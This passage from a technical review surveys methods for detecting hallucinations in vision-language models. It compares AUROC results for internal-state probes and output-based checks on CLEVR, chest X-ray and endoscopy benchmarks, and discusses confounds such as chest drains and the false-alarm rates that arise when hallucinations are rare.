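There is less evidence for errors other than invented objects, and much of it is discouraging. These are more of Lai and colleagues' AUROCs on CLEVR's questions about simple shapes:

| Model | Internal Confidence | Contextual Lens | SVAR | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 41.7 | 49.3 | 50.8 | 51.9 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 47.2 | 47.7 | 62.1 | 60.9 |
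| mPLUG-Owl3-8B | 53.8 | 65.6 | 70.7 | 63.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 51.8 | 52.4 | 51.2 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56.1 | 56.9 | 73.0 | 72.7 |

Internal Confidence is never much better than guessing, probably because it can find the wrong colour on another shape in the scene. SVAR does better on three of the models but is at chance on the other two.

Counting errors are harder still, as Contextual Lens's results showed, and CHAIR can't label them, so the usual caption tests say nothing about them.

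Trained probes could in principle learn each type of error separately. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) describes an entry to a competition on marking hallucinated passages. The team trained probes on Qwen3-VL's internal states to estimate the probability of each type of hallucination for each token of the response. They later added changes in hidden states as an input, on the theory that language patterns may override what the model has taken from the image. Such probes need examples labelled by type, which are much scarcer than object labels.

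### Medical images

Medical reports contain many denials, such as "No focal consolidation", and a wrong denial can be more dangerous than an invented finding. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) asked VLMs whether chest X-rays showed any of seven conditions. On 432 X-rays labelled as showing a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, Lingshu-7B recognised it in 67% and MedGemma-4B in 38%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B answered "no" every time. They also missed all 432 cases in a second dataset, where radiologists had outlined the collapsed area.

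Output probabilities would not have revealed the problem. On a balanced set of X-rays with and without a pneumothorax, Qwen's average confidence was 97.6%, although half of its answers were wrong. Yet a linear probe could detect the condition from the hidden states of the two models that always reported it absent. When a model wrongly writes "no pneumothorax", high agreement between "pneumothorax" and the image is evidence against the sentence, so a detector that ignores the word "no" would accept the error.

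However, the probe was partly detecting chest drains, the tubes used to let air out of the chest. Some of the X-rays were taken after treatment and show one. MedGemma and Qwen each reported a drain in more than half of 150 positive X-rays. Without the drains, the probe's AUROC on Lingshu fell from 78.6 to 59.8. A drain suggests a pneumothorax much as balloons suggest a table, but it may still be there after the lung has recovered.

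Trained detectors have done well on images from inside the gut. Lawal, Oli and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*, compared ReXTrust, a classifier that uses hidden states from the middle layer, with eight checks on the output. They had 4,392 test questions with reference answers that experts had verified. The AUROCs were:

| Model | Hallucinated answers | ReXTrust | Best output check |
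|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 76.5% | 93.0 | 59.5 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 57.3% | 90.5 | 76.3 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 74.0% | 79.9 | 56.3 |
| MedGemma-27B | 61.1% | 90.4 | 80.9 |
| Lingshu-32B | 44.1% | 91.4 | 74.7 |

The output checks do badly partly because a model can repeat the same mistake across samples. Shown an image of the cecum, the first part of the large intestine, Lingshu answered "Colon" in eight of ten samples, so SelfCheckGPT found almost no contradictions.

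The comparison gives ReXTrust an advantage, though, because Lawal and colleagues trained it on up to 2,400 labelled answers per model, while the output checks had no training. The dataset also has 12 structured questions about every image. If a model nearly always gets some of these wrong, ReXTrust can score well by recognising the question. None of the nine methods uses the question alone, so the comparison doesn't test for this. The results also don't show that ReXTrust compares the text with the image.

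The base rates are also very different from those for captions of everyday photos. Flagging every answer from MedGemma-4B would be right 76.5% of the time, and replacing a model that makes so many mistakes would help more than adding a detector.

*VIHD* (2026) tests medical answers more directly, by hiding the visual tokens that receive the most attention and measuring how the meaning of the sampled answers changes. It reports better detection than existing methods on three medical question sets. Like ReXTrust, it needs access to the model's internals.

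### Closed models

Outsiders can test closed models such as GPT and Gemini only by their output. *HalluCXR* tested six VLMs this way, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, and found that five invented findings on normal chest X-rays while reporting near-perfect confidence. Asking a model how sure it is would evidently not be a safe substitute for an internal detector.

Someone without access to the model's internals can still change the image and see whether the answer changes. CLEAR, a method from *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), splits a medical report into short statements. For each statement, a separate model finds the relevant image region, CLEAR blurs it, and the VLM writes its response again. CLEAR then checks whether the statement still appears and how much a separate image–text model's match score drops, and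 combines the two results.

CLEAR's AUROCs ranged from 68 to 80 across four datasets and four VLMs, and it had the best result in 14 of the 16 combinations. Its lead was often only a few points, and Zou and colleagues kept only the labels on which two language models agreed, which may have removed some of the hardest cases. They also found that a claim's survival after the image was blurred was, on its own, an unreliable sign of hallucination. A true claim such as "No focal consolidation" may well survive blurring, because a blurred healthy lung still shows no consolidation. All four VLMs were open models, so CLEAR remains untested on closed ones.

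The companies that run closed models can read the models' internal states, and the extra computation would be small. Lai and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 took 1.87 seconds to write an answer, while computing their own score took 0.10 seconds and computing SVAR took 0.01. On Qwen3-VL, the answer took 19.6 seconds and their score took 0.56.

The signals' accuracy on a frontier model is harder to predict. Chen, Yang and colleagues tested only small open models, and the largest in Lawal and colleagues' study has 32 billion parameters. A stronger model would probably hallucinate less, which makes false alarms matter more. Suppose only 1% of the objects it mentioned were hallucinated, and a detector still caught 69% of these while wrongly flagging 10% of the real objects. Per 1,000 objects, the detector would flag about 7 hallucinations and 99 real objects. For half of the flags to be correct,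 the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.7%.
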